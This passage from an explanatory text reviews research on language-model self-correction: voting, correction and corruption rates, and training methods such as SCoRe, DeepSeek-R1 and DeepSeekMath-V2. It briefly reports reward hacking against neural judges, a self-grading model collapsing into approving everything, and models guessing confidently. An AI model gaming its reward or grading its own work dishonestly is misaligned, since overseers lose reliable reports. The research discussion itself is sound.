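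Voting can pick the right answer even when the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of a model that is right in 30 percent of its attempts. If seven wrong answers each come up in 10 percent of attempts, the right answer wins a large enough vote. But if one wrong answer comes up in 40 percent, it wins instead, and more samples only make that result more certain. Voting therefore removes the errors that Cai and colleagues call stochastic but leaves the systematic ones.

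Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the solution, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1 percent, no better than counting every vote equally, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. At least in these older models, agreement between attempts contained information about correctness that the model's confidence in a single attempt did not.

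Voting works only where software can tell that two answers are the same, as with a number or a multiple-choice option. It is also a demanding baseline for procedures that call a model several times. Huang and colleagues tested a debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers and revised their own. After two rounds and nine responses in total, accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0 percent, compared with 76.7 percent for a single answer. A simple vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2 percent. The debate's improvement over a single answer therefore does not show that the copies corrected one another, since voting among the same number of independent answers raised accuracy more.

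### Counting corrections and corruptions

The effect of any review on accuracy follows from three numbers. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the review, c the correction rate and g the corruption rate. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − p of the total, and the review repairs a fraction c of them. Right answers make up the share p, and the review spoils a fraction g of those. Hence

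new accuracy = p + (1 − p)c − pg.

The review helps when (1 − p)c is larger than pg, which is the same as

c / g > p / (1 − p).

A review raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it repairs is more than p/(1 − p) times the share of right answers it spoils, where p is the starting accuracy. This threshold is 3 when p is 75 percent and 19 when p is 95 percent, so a good model needs a far more selective review than a mediocre one. Suppose a review repairs 40 percent of wrong answers and spoils 3 percent of right ones. At a starting accuracy of 75 percent, it gains 10 points and loses 2.25, a net gain of 7.75 points. At 95 percent, the same review gains 2 points and loses 2.85, so accuracy falls by 0.85 points.

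Reitich (2026) shows in *Correction and Corruption* that when a model starts at 95 percent accuracy, a review that turns more than one in 19 right answers into wrong ones lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error.

If the rates stay the same from one pass to the next, the formula also gives the result of repeated reviews. Accuracy stops changing when gains equal losses, and solving (1 − p)c = pg for p gives the level

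p* = c / (c + g).

Each pass multiplies the gap between the model's accuracy and p* by 1 − c − g. In the example, p* is about 93 percent and the multiplier is 0.57. A model that starts at 75 percent rises to 82.8, then 87.2, then 89.7 percent, and continues towards 93. A model that starts at 95 percent falls towards 93. The value of p* does not depend on the starting accuracy, and it is below 100 percent whenever the review changes any right answers to wrong ones.

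Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (EMNLP 2025). They tested it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, and eight sets of problems. To prompt a review, they asked the question again after the model's previous answer. They used the rates from one round to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the measured curves. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same.

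Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, reached the same break-even condition using a two-state Markov model, in which the chance that an answer is correct after a review depends only on whether it was correct before it. They recommend measuring both rates and repeating the review only while the condition holds.

### When the rates do not stay constant

For a single question, a constant rate is a reasonable assumption as long as the model sees only its latest answer, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. But in Self-Refine, the context also contains every earlier draft and criticism, so the third review is a different task from the first.

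Another difficulty is that the correction rate for a set of questions is an average, so it can fall from one pass to the next. Suppose 100 answers are wrong. Half are slips, which a review repairs 80 percent of the time, and half are misunderstandings, which it never repairs. The first pass repairs 40 answers, a correction rate of 40 percent. That leaves 10 slips and 50 misunderstandings, so the second pass repairs only 8 of the remaining 60, or 13 percent. If the review never spoils a right answer, the formula with a constant rate predicts that accuracy will approach 100 percent, but the 50 misunderstandings would remain after any number of passes.

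Reitich measured the effect of such differences using arithmetic problems with five levels of difficulty. He estimated correction and corruption rates on some problems and used them to predict accuracy on others. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, predictions from a single pair of rates were off by about 0.8 points on average. When the new problems all came from one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced that error to 3.8 points.

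Repeated self-review has another limitation that the formula does not capture. Brilliant analyses a model whose verdicts all share the same blind spots but are otherwise independent. Under that assumption, no number of self-reviews can provide more information about correctness than those blind spots let through. Five approvals in a row may therefore be little better evidence than one.

### What the right answers contribute

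The paper by Huang and colleagues was the turning point in this debate because it explained why several earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction on reasoning problems. In those studies, the researchers' software compared each answer with the answer key and asked the model for a revision only if the answer was wrong.

Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without an answer key. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4 got 191 right at the first attempt. With the key, this rose to 195. Without it, the model reviewed every answer and decided for itself what to change, and the number right fell from 191 to 183 after one round and 178 after two.

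When an answer key determines which answers the model revises, g is zero, because right answers are never revised and so cannot become wrong. Any correction is then a net gain. The key also detects the errors for the model, and error detection was the weak point in Madaan's mathematical results. In real use there is no key, because people use the model to get answers they don't already have.

On multiple-choice questions, using the answer key can make even guessing look like self-correction. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, rose from 75.8 to 89.7 percent. The model corrected about 57 percent of its errors in at most two rounds, but picking at random from the untried options would have corrected 50 percent. Without the key, its accuracy fell to 38.1 percent after one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the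 wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards a different option.

The published totals for GPT-4 don't show how many wrong answers the model corrected or how many right answers it changed to wrong ones, but Reitich worked out the limits. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the first review without the answer key corrected between 0 and 9 answers and spoiled between 8 and 17. With the answer key, the model must have corrected exactly four. If it corrected the same four without the key, it also spoiled twelve right answers.

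Part of the loss in accuracy may come from the wording of the request. One common prompt was to review the answer and "find problems", which implies that there are some. GPT-3.5 correctly worked out the price of a daily purchase of yogurt, but after this prompt it labeled its answer a mistake. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0 to 43.5 percent after one round of review when it was prompted to report serious problems, but only to 58.0 percent when it was prompted to verify whether the answer was correct. With GPT-4 Turbo, the neutral wording lowered accuracy by half a point. None of the wordings that Huang and colleagues tried improved accuracy.

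Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the research up to May 2024 and reached much the same view. They asked whether each experiment had started from the best answer the model could give with the information available. Self-Refine failed this test because its opening prompts were weak, and studies that used an answer key did not represent any realistic application. After setting such cases aside, they found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers divide into parts that can be checked separately, as in Chain-of-Verification. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback or with fine-tuning on a large amount of data. They concluded that the bottleneck is producing the feedback.

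The survey predates most reasoning models, so its negative finding describes an earlier generation. Its standard for a fair experiment still applies.

### The rates belong to a procedure

Reitich's experiments suggest that the correction rate can be a misleading measure of a model's ability to correct itself. He recommends a "paired audit", which records whether the answer to each problem was right before and after a given step. In one experiment, he gave 500 arithmetic problems to two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Each model solved the problems alone and then again with the other model's worked solution in its context.

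| Model answering | Solution supplied | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the solution | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral's | 83.8% | 67.4% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 |
| Mistral | Llama 3.2's | 34.6% | 85.2% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 |

The new material came from another model, so this is not self-review, but it shows that a correction rate means little by itself. Llama 3.2 repaired 40 percent of its errors, the same rate as in the example above, and still lost 16 points because it also changed 27 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. Mistral gained 51 points from a much better source of solutions.

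Another of Reitich's tests comes closer to self-review. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 small tasks, and 357 passed their tests. When the model revised these working programs with no further help, 28 (7.8 percent) stopped working. When its context also included material from Mistral, 100 stopped working. Reitich had the model revise only the working programs, so the experiment measured how often revision breaks programs but not how often it repairs them. Reviewing all 960 would have increased the number of working programs if the model had also repaired more than 28 of the 603 failing ones.

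Even the order of the answers can change the correction and corruption rates. In a test on GSM8K, a third model, Qwen 2.5, chose between an original answer, listed first, and three alternatives. It tended to choose whatever came first. Shuffling the answers raised the estimated correction rate from 25.5 to 34.9 percent and the corruption rate from 1.7 to 8.4 percent. Accuracy changed little, from 79.5 to 77.0 percent on 200 problems, so most of the change would not be visible from accuracy alone.

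### Newer models and answers that are easy to check

More recent results are better, though uneven. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had models from four families review their own answers without an answer key or other outside help, and compared the reviewed answers with the first ones. When they pooled the results across models, review significantly improved performance on every benchmark.

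The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the task is to set every variable to true or false so that all the conditions in a list, such as "A is true or B is false", hold. Finding such a setting can require a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the list. Accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 34.6 to 65.0 percent for Mistral Large. On average, the review removed about 66 percent of the errors. It changed answers from right to wrong on at most 2.1 percent of the problems for each model.

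That 2.1 percent is a share of all problems. The correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that became right, and the corruption rate is the share of initially right answers that became wrong. The table compares SAT with the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions whose answers are hard to check without the relevant knowledge.

| Model | SAT: wrong answers corrected | SAT: right answers spoiled | Exam: wrong answers corrected | Exam: right answers spoiled |
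|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 57% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 on SAT, 2.5 on the exam) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

On the exam, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy still rose because they had few right answers to lose. DeepSeek went from 13.5 to 20.0 percent. If it had started at 50 percent and had corrected and corrupted answers at the same rates, the review would have lowered its accuracy to about 27 percent. The corruption rates are rough because they rest on few right answers, but they suggest that many of those answers were lucky guesses and that the review amounted to guessing again.

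Stav and colleagues also found that review sometimes made results worse. On BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the multiple-choice scores of Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell slightly. Haiku also did worse after review at Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. It changed its clue in about 99 percent of turns, whether or not the first clue was good.

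To find out what made a task suitable for review, Stav and colleagues had two other models rate each BBEH task for how easily its answers could be checked and how much reasoning it needed. The average gain from review was higher on tasks with answers that were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on tasks that needed more reasoning (0.54). These correlations are only tentative evidence because the ratings came from language models.

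The SAT result supports the argument that checking can be easier than producing, and it contradicts any claim that self-review never works. However, Stav and colleagues did not compare self-review with a majority vote or another use of the same extra computation, so part of the gain may come from attempting the problem a second time. The property that makes a SAT answer easy for a model to check also makes it even easier for a short program to check, and the program would not cause any right answers to be replaced with wrong ones.

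*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), which introduced the CorrectBench benchmark, reports a similar trend across common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. It concludes that modern models are increasingly capable of genuine self-correction. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, improved consistently even though its first answers were already good. Longer chains of correction brought diminishing returns. Some of the methods tested searched the web, so the paper's overall conclusion is not only about models reviewing their answers unaided.

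Results were less favourable in Liu and Meng's experiments, which used school mathematics, harder mathematics and common-sense questions that require several steps of reasoning. Repeated review raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by 3.4 points and that of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, and left o4-mini's unchanged. The other models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. Only the three that did not lose accuracy changed fewer than 0.5 percent of their right answers to wrong ones.

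These findings are compatible with the gains that Stav and colleagues measured. A strong model gets most easy problems right on its first attempt, so the break-even condition is strict, and even rare changes from right to wrong outweigh the few corrections that remain possible. A model that starts at 35 percent accuracy on a logic puzzle has many more wrong answers to correct.

The corruption rate was also easier to change than the correction rate. When Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising anything, its corruption rate fell from 2 percent to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points from repeated review became a gain of 0.2. The instruction made almost no difference to models that already corrupted very few answers. They also tried a stopping rule based on the model's stated confidence. It halted the harmful revisions, but asking for the confidence itself caused a loss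 of 3.8 points. They interpret these results to mean that a prompt can stop a review from doing damage, but a higher correction rate probably requires training. The gain of only 0.2 points fits this interpretation, since a model that leaves every right answer alone can improve only by correcting wrong ones.

### Whether stronger models make more stubborn errors

A high starting accuracy makes the break-even condition harder to meet even if the correction rate stays the same, and Li argues that the correction rate also falls. In his experiment on 500 school problems, DeepSeek's chat model was the most accurate, at 94 percent, but corrected only 16.7 percent of its errors when asked to check them. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which were right on 66 and 70 percent of the problems, corrected 27 and 29 percent. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation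 slips made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors but 22 percent of DeepSeek's, which more often came from misreading the problem or reasoning wrongly about it.

The evidence that the models differ after one review is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected 5 of them, so its true correction rate could plausibly be between 6 and 35 percent, a range that includes the other two models' results. The models also classified their own errors, and a model that misunderstood a problem may not detect the misunderstanding.

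The contrast is much clearer after three rounds, when GPT-3.5 had corrected 68 percent of its errors and Claude 61 percent, but DeepSeek only 20 percent. We would expect this if most of the weaker models' mistakes were slips that another attempt might avoid. However, Li tested review only on wrong answers, so these figures don't account for the right answers that three rounds of review would have changed to wrong ones.

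Differences in problem difficulty could explain the contrast, even if stronger models don't fail in a special way. All three models worked on the same problems, and the ones DeepSeek got wrong were probably harder on average than the ones GPT-3.5 got wrong. Comparing the models only on problems that all three got wrong would separate the effect of problem difficulty from the effect of the kind of error.

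Asking a model to locate its mistake first did not reliably help either. When the model was given a hint based on its own guess at the faulty step, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 27 to 15 percent and Claude's from 29 to 13 percent. DeepSeek corrected 8 errors instead of 5, a difference too small to support a conclusion. The model making the guess has already missed the error once, and if it guesses wrong, the hint directs its next attempt to a step that was correct.

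## Training a model to catch its own errors

A prompt can stop a model from changing right answers to wrong ones when it reviews them, but Liu and Meng suspected that only training would make it correct more of its wrong answers. In the running total, fine-tuning could make 111 more likely after "85 + 26 =", or it could make "wait, that should be 111" more likely once the model has written 101. Either change would reduce the number of wrong totals, but only the second is error correction.

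Neither change adds a check when the model runs. If the model retracts the 101 in 60 percent of cases, the mistake stays in the output in the other 40 percent.

Training can change the starting accuracy, the correction rate and the corruption rate, so a higher final score does not show that a model has become better at correcting itself.

### Imitating examples of corrections

The obvious way to teach a model self-correction is to show it examples. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and MATH, a collection of competition math problems. The model answered each problem, was asked to look for a possible error, and then answered again.

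STaR fine-tuned the model only on cases in which a wrong first answer became a right second one. Pair-SFT fine-tuned it on artificial corrections, made by putting a right solution after a wrong one to the same problem. Kumar and colleagues also tried both methods with extra examples in which the first answer was already right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The table shows their results as correction and corruption rates, and includes their own method, SCoRe.

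| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR with extra right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Pair-SFT with extra right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

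STaR trained the model only on examples that began with a wrong answer, and the model still changed answers that were already right. Adding examples that began with a right answer to Pair-SFT's training data produced a model that did not change its answers at all.

Kumar and colleagues identified two causes. One is that the training examples contain the original model's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. During Pair-SFT, the model got steadily better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own new ones. Kumar told VentureBeat that a model may learn "how to fix the base model's mistakes" without becoming able to detect its own. The artificial errors that Wu and colleagues used had the same defect.

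The other cause is that a model can do well on the training examples without learning to correct anything, by giving the best first answer it can and then repeating it. The fine-tuned models often returned their first answer unchanged.

### Rewarding improvement between attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the text that scored well. The mistakes in the training data are therefore always the current model's own, which removes the mismatch. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded correct second answers, the model still stopped changing its answers. Its first and second answers both improved while the gap between them stayed the same, because repeating a good answer received the same reward as correcting a bad one.

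SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, avoids this in two stages:

1. Training rewards right second answers, while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. With the first answers held roughly fixed, the model can earn more only by revising better.
2. Training rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and α is a positive number, ideally above 1.

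With α = 2, two right answers receive a total reward of 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one receives 3, and a right answer followed by a wrong one receives −1. Because the scheme rewards correcting a mistake more than making none, it could teach a model to write bad first answers. That does not seem to have happened in mathematics, where the accuracy of first answers rose by 7.4 percentage points.

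In mathematics, reviewing its answers lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of that 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones. SCoRe improved correction more in programming. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks, it raised the share of wrong answers that Gemini 1.0 Pro corrected from 17 to 32 percent, and the accuracy gain from review rose from 3.0 to 12.2 points.

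Kumar and colleagues also compared SCoRe with simpler uses of the same resources. A model trained by reinforcement learning on single answers was right 61.8 percent of the time on its first attempt, 2.6 points below SCoRe's accuracy on its second. When the model generated 32 independent solutions per problem, taking a majority vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points, so the revisions helped more than the same number of additional first attempts.

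The training scores came from an answer key for the math problems and test suites for the programs. At run time the model had neither, and it was asked to review its first answer without being told whether that answer was right. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of review, so later rounds may help less.

### Rewarding only the final answer

SCoRe rewards correction directly, but reasoning models mostly acquired their habit of checking from a simpler scheme. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, documented it in detail for a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They started from a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. For each question:

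1. The model writes 16 solutions, each with its working followed by a final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the key, or runs the code against tests, and assigns a reward. A smaller set of rules covers the format.
3. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those of the others less likely.

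If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, and the reward is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, each right solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

Training can reinforce error correction even when the reward does not explicitly include checking. Suppose one solution to the running total contains the error 85 + 26 = 101, followed by "wait" and a correction, while another contains the same error but never corrects it. Only the corrected solution ends at 184, so training makes its text more likely, including the "wait".

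R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its solutions grew much longer, and at one point its use of "wait" rose suddenly. Guo and colleagues say that self-verification emerged by itself. But it may not have been entirely new to the model, since they also report that the web pages in the base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. They also say that reinforcement learning selects good solutions from those the base model can already produce.

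The DeepSeek researchers name three requirements for this kind of training: hard questions, enough computing power and "a reliable verifier". For reasoning problems, they did not use a neural network to assign the reward, because during long training the model tends to find outputs that such a judge scores highly even though they are not good, a problem called reward hacking. They did use neural judges for helpfulness and harmlessness when training the final model, DeepSeek-R1, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

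### How often a second look changes the answer

A model that writes "wait, let me check" has not necessarily corrected anything. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what followed such passages when eight reasoning models worked on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to mark every line that stated a candidate final answer, and a program to check each one against the answer key. They defined a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next.

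More than 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2 percent corrected a wrong answer. Reflections used between 17 and 48 percent of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

The same pattern appeared in training. Reinforcement learning made one 7-billion-parameter model's first answers 7.7 points more accurate, but increased the contribution of its reflections by only 0.1 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on example solutions, varying the share that included a successful correction from none to all. That share made no consistent difference to how often the models fixed a wrong candidate answer, which stayed at about 4 to 6 percent per reflection.

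These figures make correction look rarer than it is, because most reflections follow a right answer and have nothing to correct. Qwen3-8B scored 80.9 percent when software stopped it at its first candidate answer and 84.7 percent when it could continue. Continuing therefore reduced errors by about a fifth, net of any it introduced.

The count also leaves out corrections made before the first candidate answer. If a model corrects the erroneous 101 on line 3 of the running total before reaching a final total, it gets credit for a right first answer. Some of the improvement in first answers may therefore come from better correction, but this experiment cannot show how much.

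A model's hesitation is not a good guide to which answers need correcting. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models were somewhat uncertain when they began passages that only confirmed reasoning that was already correct.

### Silent recovery and its limits

A reasoning model can also recover from an error without writing a correction. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the working of four open models. In one case the working concluded with $20, and the model then gave the right answer, $18. The three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs recovered silently in 55 to 78 percent of cases on school problems and corrected the error explicitly in less than 6 percent. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected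 the error explicitly in 43 percent of cases and recovered silently in another 20 percent.

The silent recoveries persisted when Phan and colleagues used unpublished problems, which tested whether the models had memorised the answers. They also persisted when the researchers hid the question, which tested whether the models had solved the problem again from scratch after finishing the working.

To study how the models correct errors, the researchers averaged the models' activations during final answers written after a planted error, then subtracted the average for ordinary right answers. They call the resulting direction the critique vector. In Qwen3-4B, the words most closely associated with it included "wrongly" and "Nope". The vector causally affects correction. Adding it while Qwen3-4B worked raised accuracy on school problems with planted errors from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting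 it lowered accuracy to just above 50 percent.

Natural errors were again much harder to correct than planted ones. When a model's own working on the school problems reached a wrong conclusion, its final answer was right only about 5 to 11 percent of the time. Tsui found similar rates for natural errors in smaller models. On problems without planted errors, adding the critique vector usually changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Phan and colleagues suggest that errors on the hardest problems may come from missing knowledge, which a stronger tendency to criticise does not supply.

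Small models may benefit little even from seeing the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong solution and the correct answer, and asked them to write a hint that did not reveal the answer. When the models tried again with their hints, accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points, and models trained to reason gained no more than the others. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails when shown the answer would also fail without it. This claim is too strong, because writing a useful hint is a different task from repairing a solution. The experiment also limited the models to 2,048 tokens, far fewer than reasoning models often use.

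### Learning to grade one's own proofs

An answer key cannot grade a proof, because a proof has to be right at every step and may have no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model asked to write a proof and grade it in one go tended to call it correct, even when a separately trained grader easily found flaws. They set out to train the model to grade as strictly as that grader:

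1. Mathematicians score a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). A verifier model learns to reproduce those scores, with a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s the experts'.
2. The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. Mathematicians therefore also grade the verifier's criticisms, and a "meta-verifier" learns from those grades to judge whether the faults it lists are real. Its judgment becomes part of the verifier's reward.
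3. A generator writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof. The proof's score from the verifier makes up 76 percent of the reward. The other 24 percent depends on whether the generator's own score matches the verifier's and whether its criticisms hold up.

When the generator writes a worthless proof, it earns nothing for giving the proof full marks, but 0.24 for scoring it 0 and correctly explaining why. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The generator can therefore best raise its reward by finding and fixing faults before it finishes.

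As the proofs improved, grading them by hand became slower. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the human graders with an automatic procedure. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every fault it reported. A proof received a low score only if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reported faults, and a score of 1 only if it confirmed none. They discarded unclear cases or passed them to experts.

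The finished model could use its own assessments to select and improve proofs. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times, then revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping when a proof passed all 64 assessments. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal performance, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90.

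On these contests, 64 approvals from the model were good evidence that a proof was correct. Its proofs passed all 64 assessments on the problems it fully solved, and on the others it usually identified the real faults. Brilliant warns, however, that 64 assessments by one model could all miss the same kind of error.

### How a self-grading model can come to approve everything

DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier was a separate model whose weights stayed fixed while the generator was trained. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one model both generates and verifies, so that training changes both abilities at once. The task was to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". The model wrote a response and then answered yes or no to whether it met each requirement.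 The reward was the share of yes answers.

Left to itself, this arrangement fails in a few steps:

1. The model writes a response that meets two of the three requirements. The same weights produce the verdicts, so a fault that the model tends to make may also be one that it tends to miss.
2. Training raises the reward. It can do so by improving the responses or by making "yes" more likely, and the reward does not distinguish between them.
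3. As "yes" becomes more likely, poor responses earn nearly as much as good ones.
4. Once almost every response earns full marks, the reward no longer favours better responses, and their quality can fall without any effect on the score.

Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". In their experiment, a model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following that a program can grade, fell from 73.9 percent to 55.1 percent over 400 training steps.

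They prevented the collapse by changing how they trained the model to grade. They used examples with known verdicts, which gave its "yes" votes a basis other than its current habits. They added the model's own recent responses, labelled by repeated votes, so that it also practised on its current mistakes. They took several votes on every requirement to reduce noise. They also penalised "yes" votes on disputed requirements in responses that had not passed in full. This penalty needed tuning because too strong a version suppressed deserved approvals.

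With all of these measures, the model reached 77.0 percent after 100 steps, about 3 points above where it started. Outside graders helped much more. Training on the verdicts of OpenAI's open models raised the score to 84.2 and 85.0 percent after 500 steps, and training with a program that checked the requirements exactly raised it to 88.9 percent. The runs differed in length, but the outside graders had already brought the model to 82.4 and 84.0 percent by 200 steps.

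Dash and colleagues also used the original model as a fixed grader, so training could not make the grader more lenient. After 200 steps the trained model scored 73.8 percent, almost the same as before training. Keeping the grader's weights fixed prevented a collapse, but the model could not learn anything from a grader no better than itself.

### Where the reward comes from

In each of these projects, evidence from outside the model entered during training.

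| Method | Evidence during training | Evidence when the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe | Answer keys and program tests | The model's second look |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Answer keys and program tests | The model's own working |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Experts' scores of proofs and criticisms, later replaced by automatic labels | The model's own assessments |
| Soft-SVeRL, self-grading | The model's verdicts, known verdicts on some examples, and lists of requirements written by another model | The model's own working |

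Training can change the process that produces a model's errors, which weakens the strong thesis's argument that the model's review inherits the failures of that process. The generator that praised its own faulty proofs learned to find the faults in them, on contest problems that were not in its training data. But this change depended on a verifier that was more reliable than the model at the time. Much of the need for outside evidence therefore moved from use to training, where one set of expert grades can improve the answers to many later problems.

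Optimists can point to what such models now do on their own. A long proof fails if it contains even one serious error, so DeepSeekMath-V2 must have left very few in its contest proofs. A year later, an unreleased OpenAI model made progress on hundreds of research problems in mathematics. The finding that reflections rarely change an answer is no objection to relying on such a proof, because its user need not care whether the model avoided errors or repaired them. These successes are in mathematics, though, where developers can obtain dependable grades. Guo and colleagues call training on tasks that lack them, such as writing, an open problem.

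### Facts the model never learned

Checking its reasoning does not help a model with facts that it cannot work out by reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME 2024 math exam but only 30.1 percent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. R1-Zero scored 30.3 percent on SimpleQA.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why such errors arise even when the training text contains no mistakes. They show that a base model generates errors at least roughly twice as often as it misjudges whether a statement is valid. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned someone's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 others. They also show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

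A model that lacks a fact could still avoid an error by saying that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and received three different wrong dates. They attribute such guessing largely to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a guess has probability q of being right, guessing scores q points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score unless q is zero.

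Suppose that two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the rest and scores 60. The other guesses and gets 4 of the remaining 40 right, so it scores 64 and makes 36 false statements. If each wrong answer cost a point, the scores would be 60 and 28. In general, with a penalty of k points for a wrong answer, guessing pays only when

q > k / (1 + k),

which is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 75 percent for a penalty of 3.

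*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including SWE-bench for programming and Humanity's Last Exam. It adds that models trained on human preferences learn to sound confident because the people who rate answers often prefer confident ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few extra tests for false statements will not outweigh these incentives, and that the main tests have to stop penalising models for declining to answer.

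The accuracy reward in R1-Zero's training likewise gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong number. Training that teaches a model to check its arithmetic can therefore also encourage it to guess when checking has failed. Developers can address this by changing the reward. DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards a model for admitting that its proof is flawed, although this again requires a verifier that can check whether the admission is true.

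## Giving the model retrieved documents

A model that never learned someone's birthday cannot recover it by reviewing its own answer, but it can copy the date from a page that gives it. Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), puts such pages in the model's context. The model still writes the answer, and in many systems it chooses what to search for and what to read.

### From the question to the answer

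Suppose a user asks when Tower Bridge in London opened. The answer is 1894, but construction began in 1886, and a model may confuse the two dates. A retrieval system handles the question in four steps:

1. The system forms a search query. In the simplest design it uses the question unchanged, so the model decides nothing.
2. A search program compares the query with a collection of documents and returns the best matches. These come from outside the model, but the program ranks them by how well they fit the query, which is no guarantee that they are true.
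3. Software places the passages in the context beside the question.
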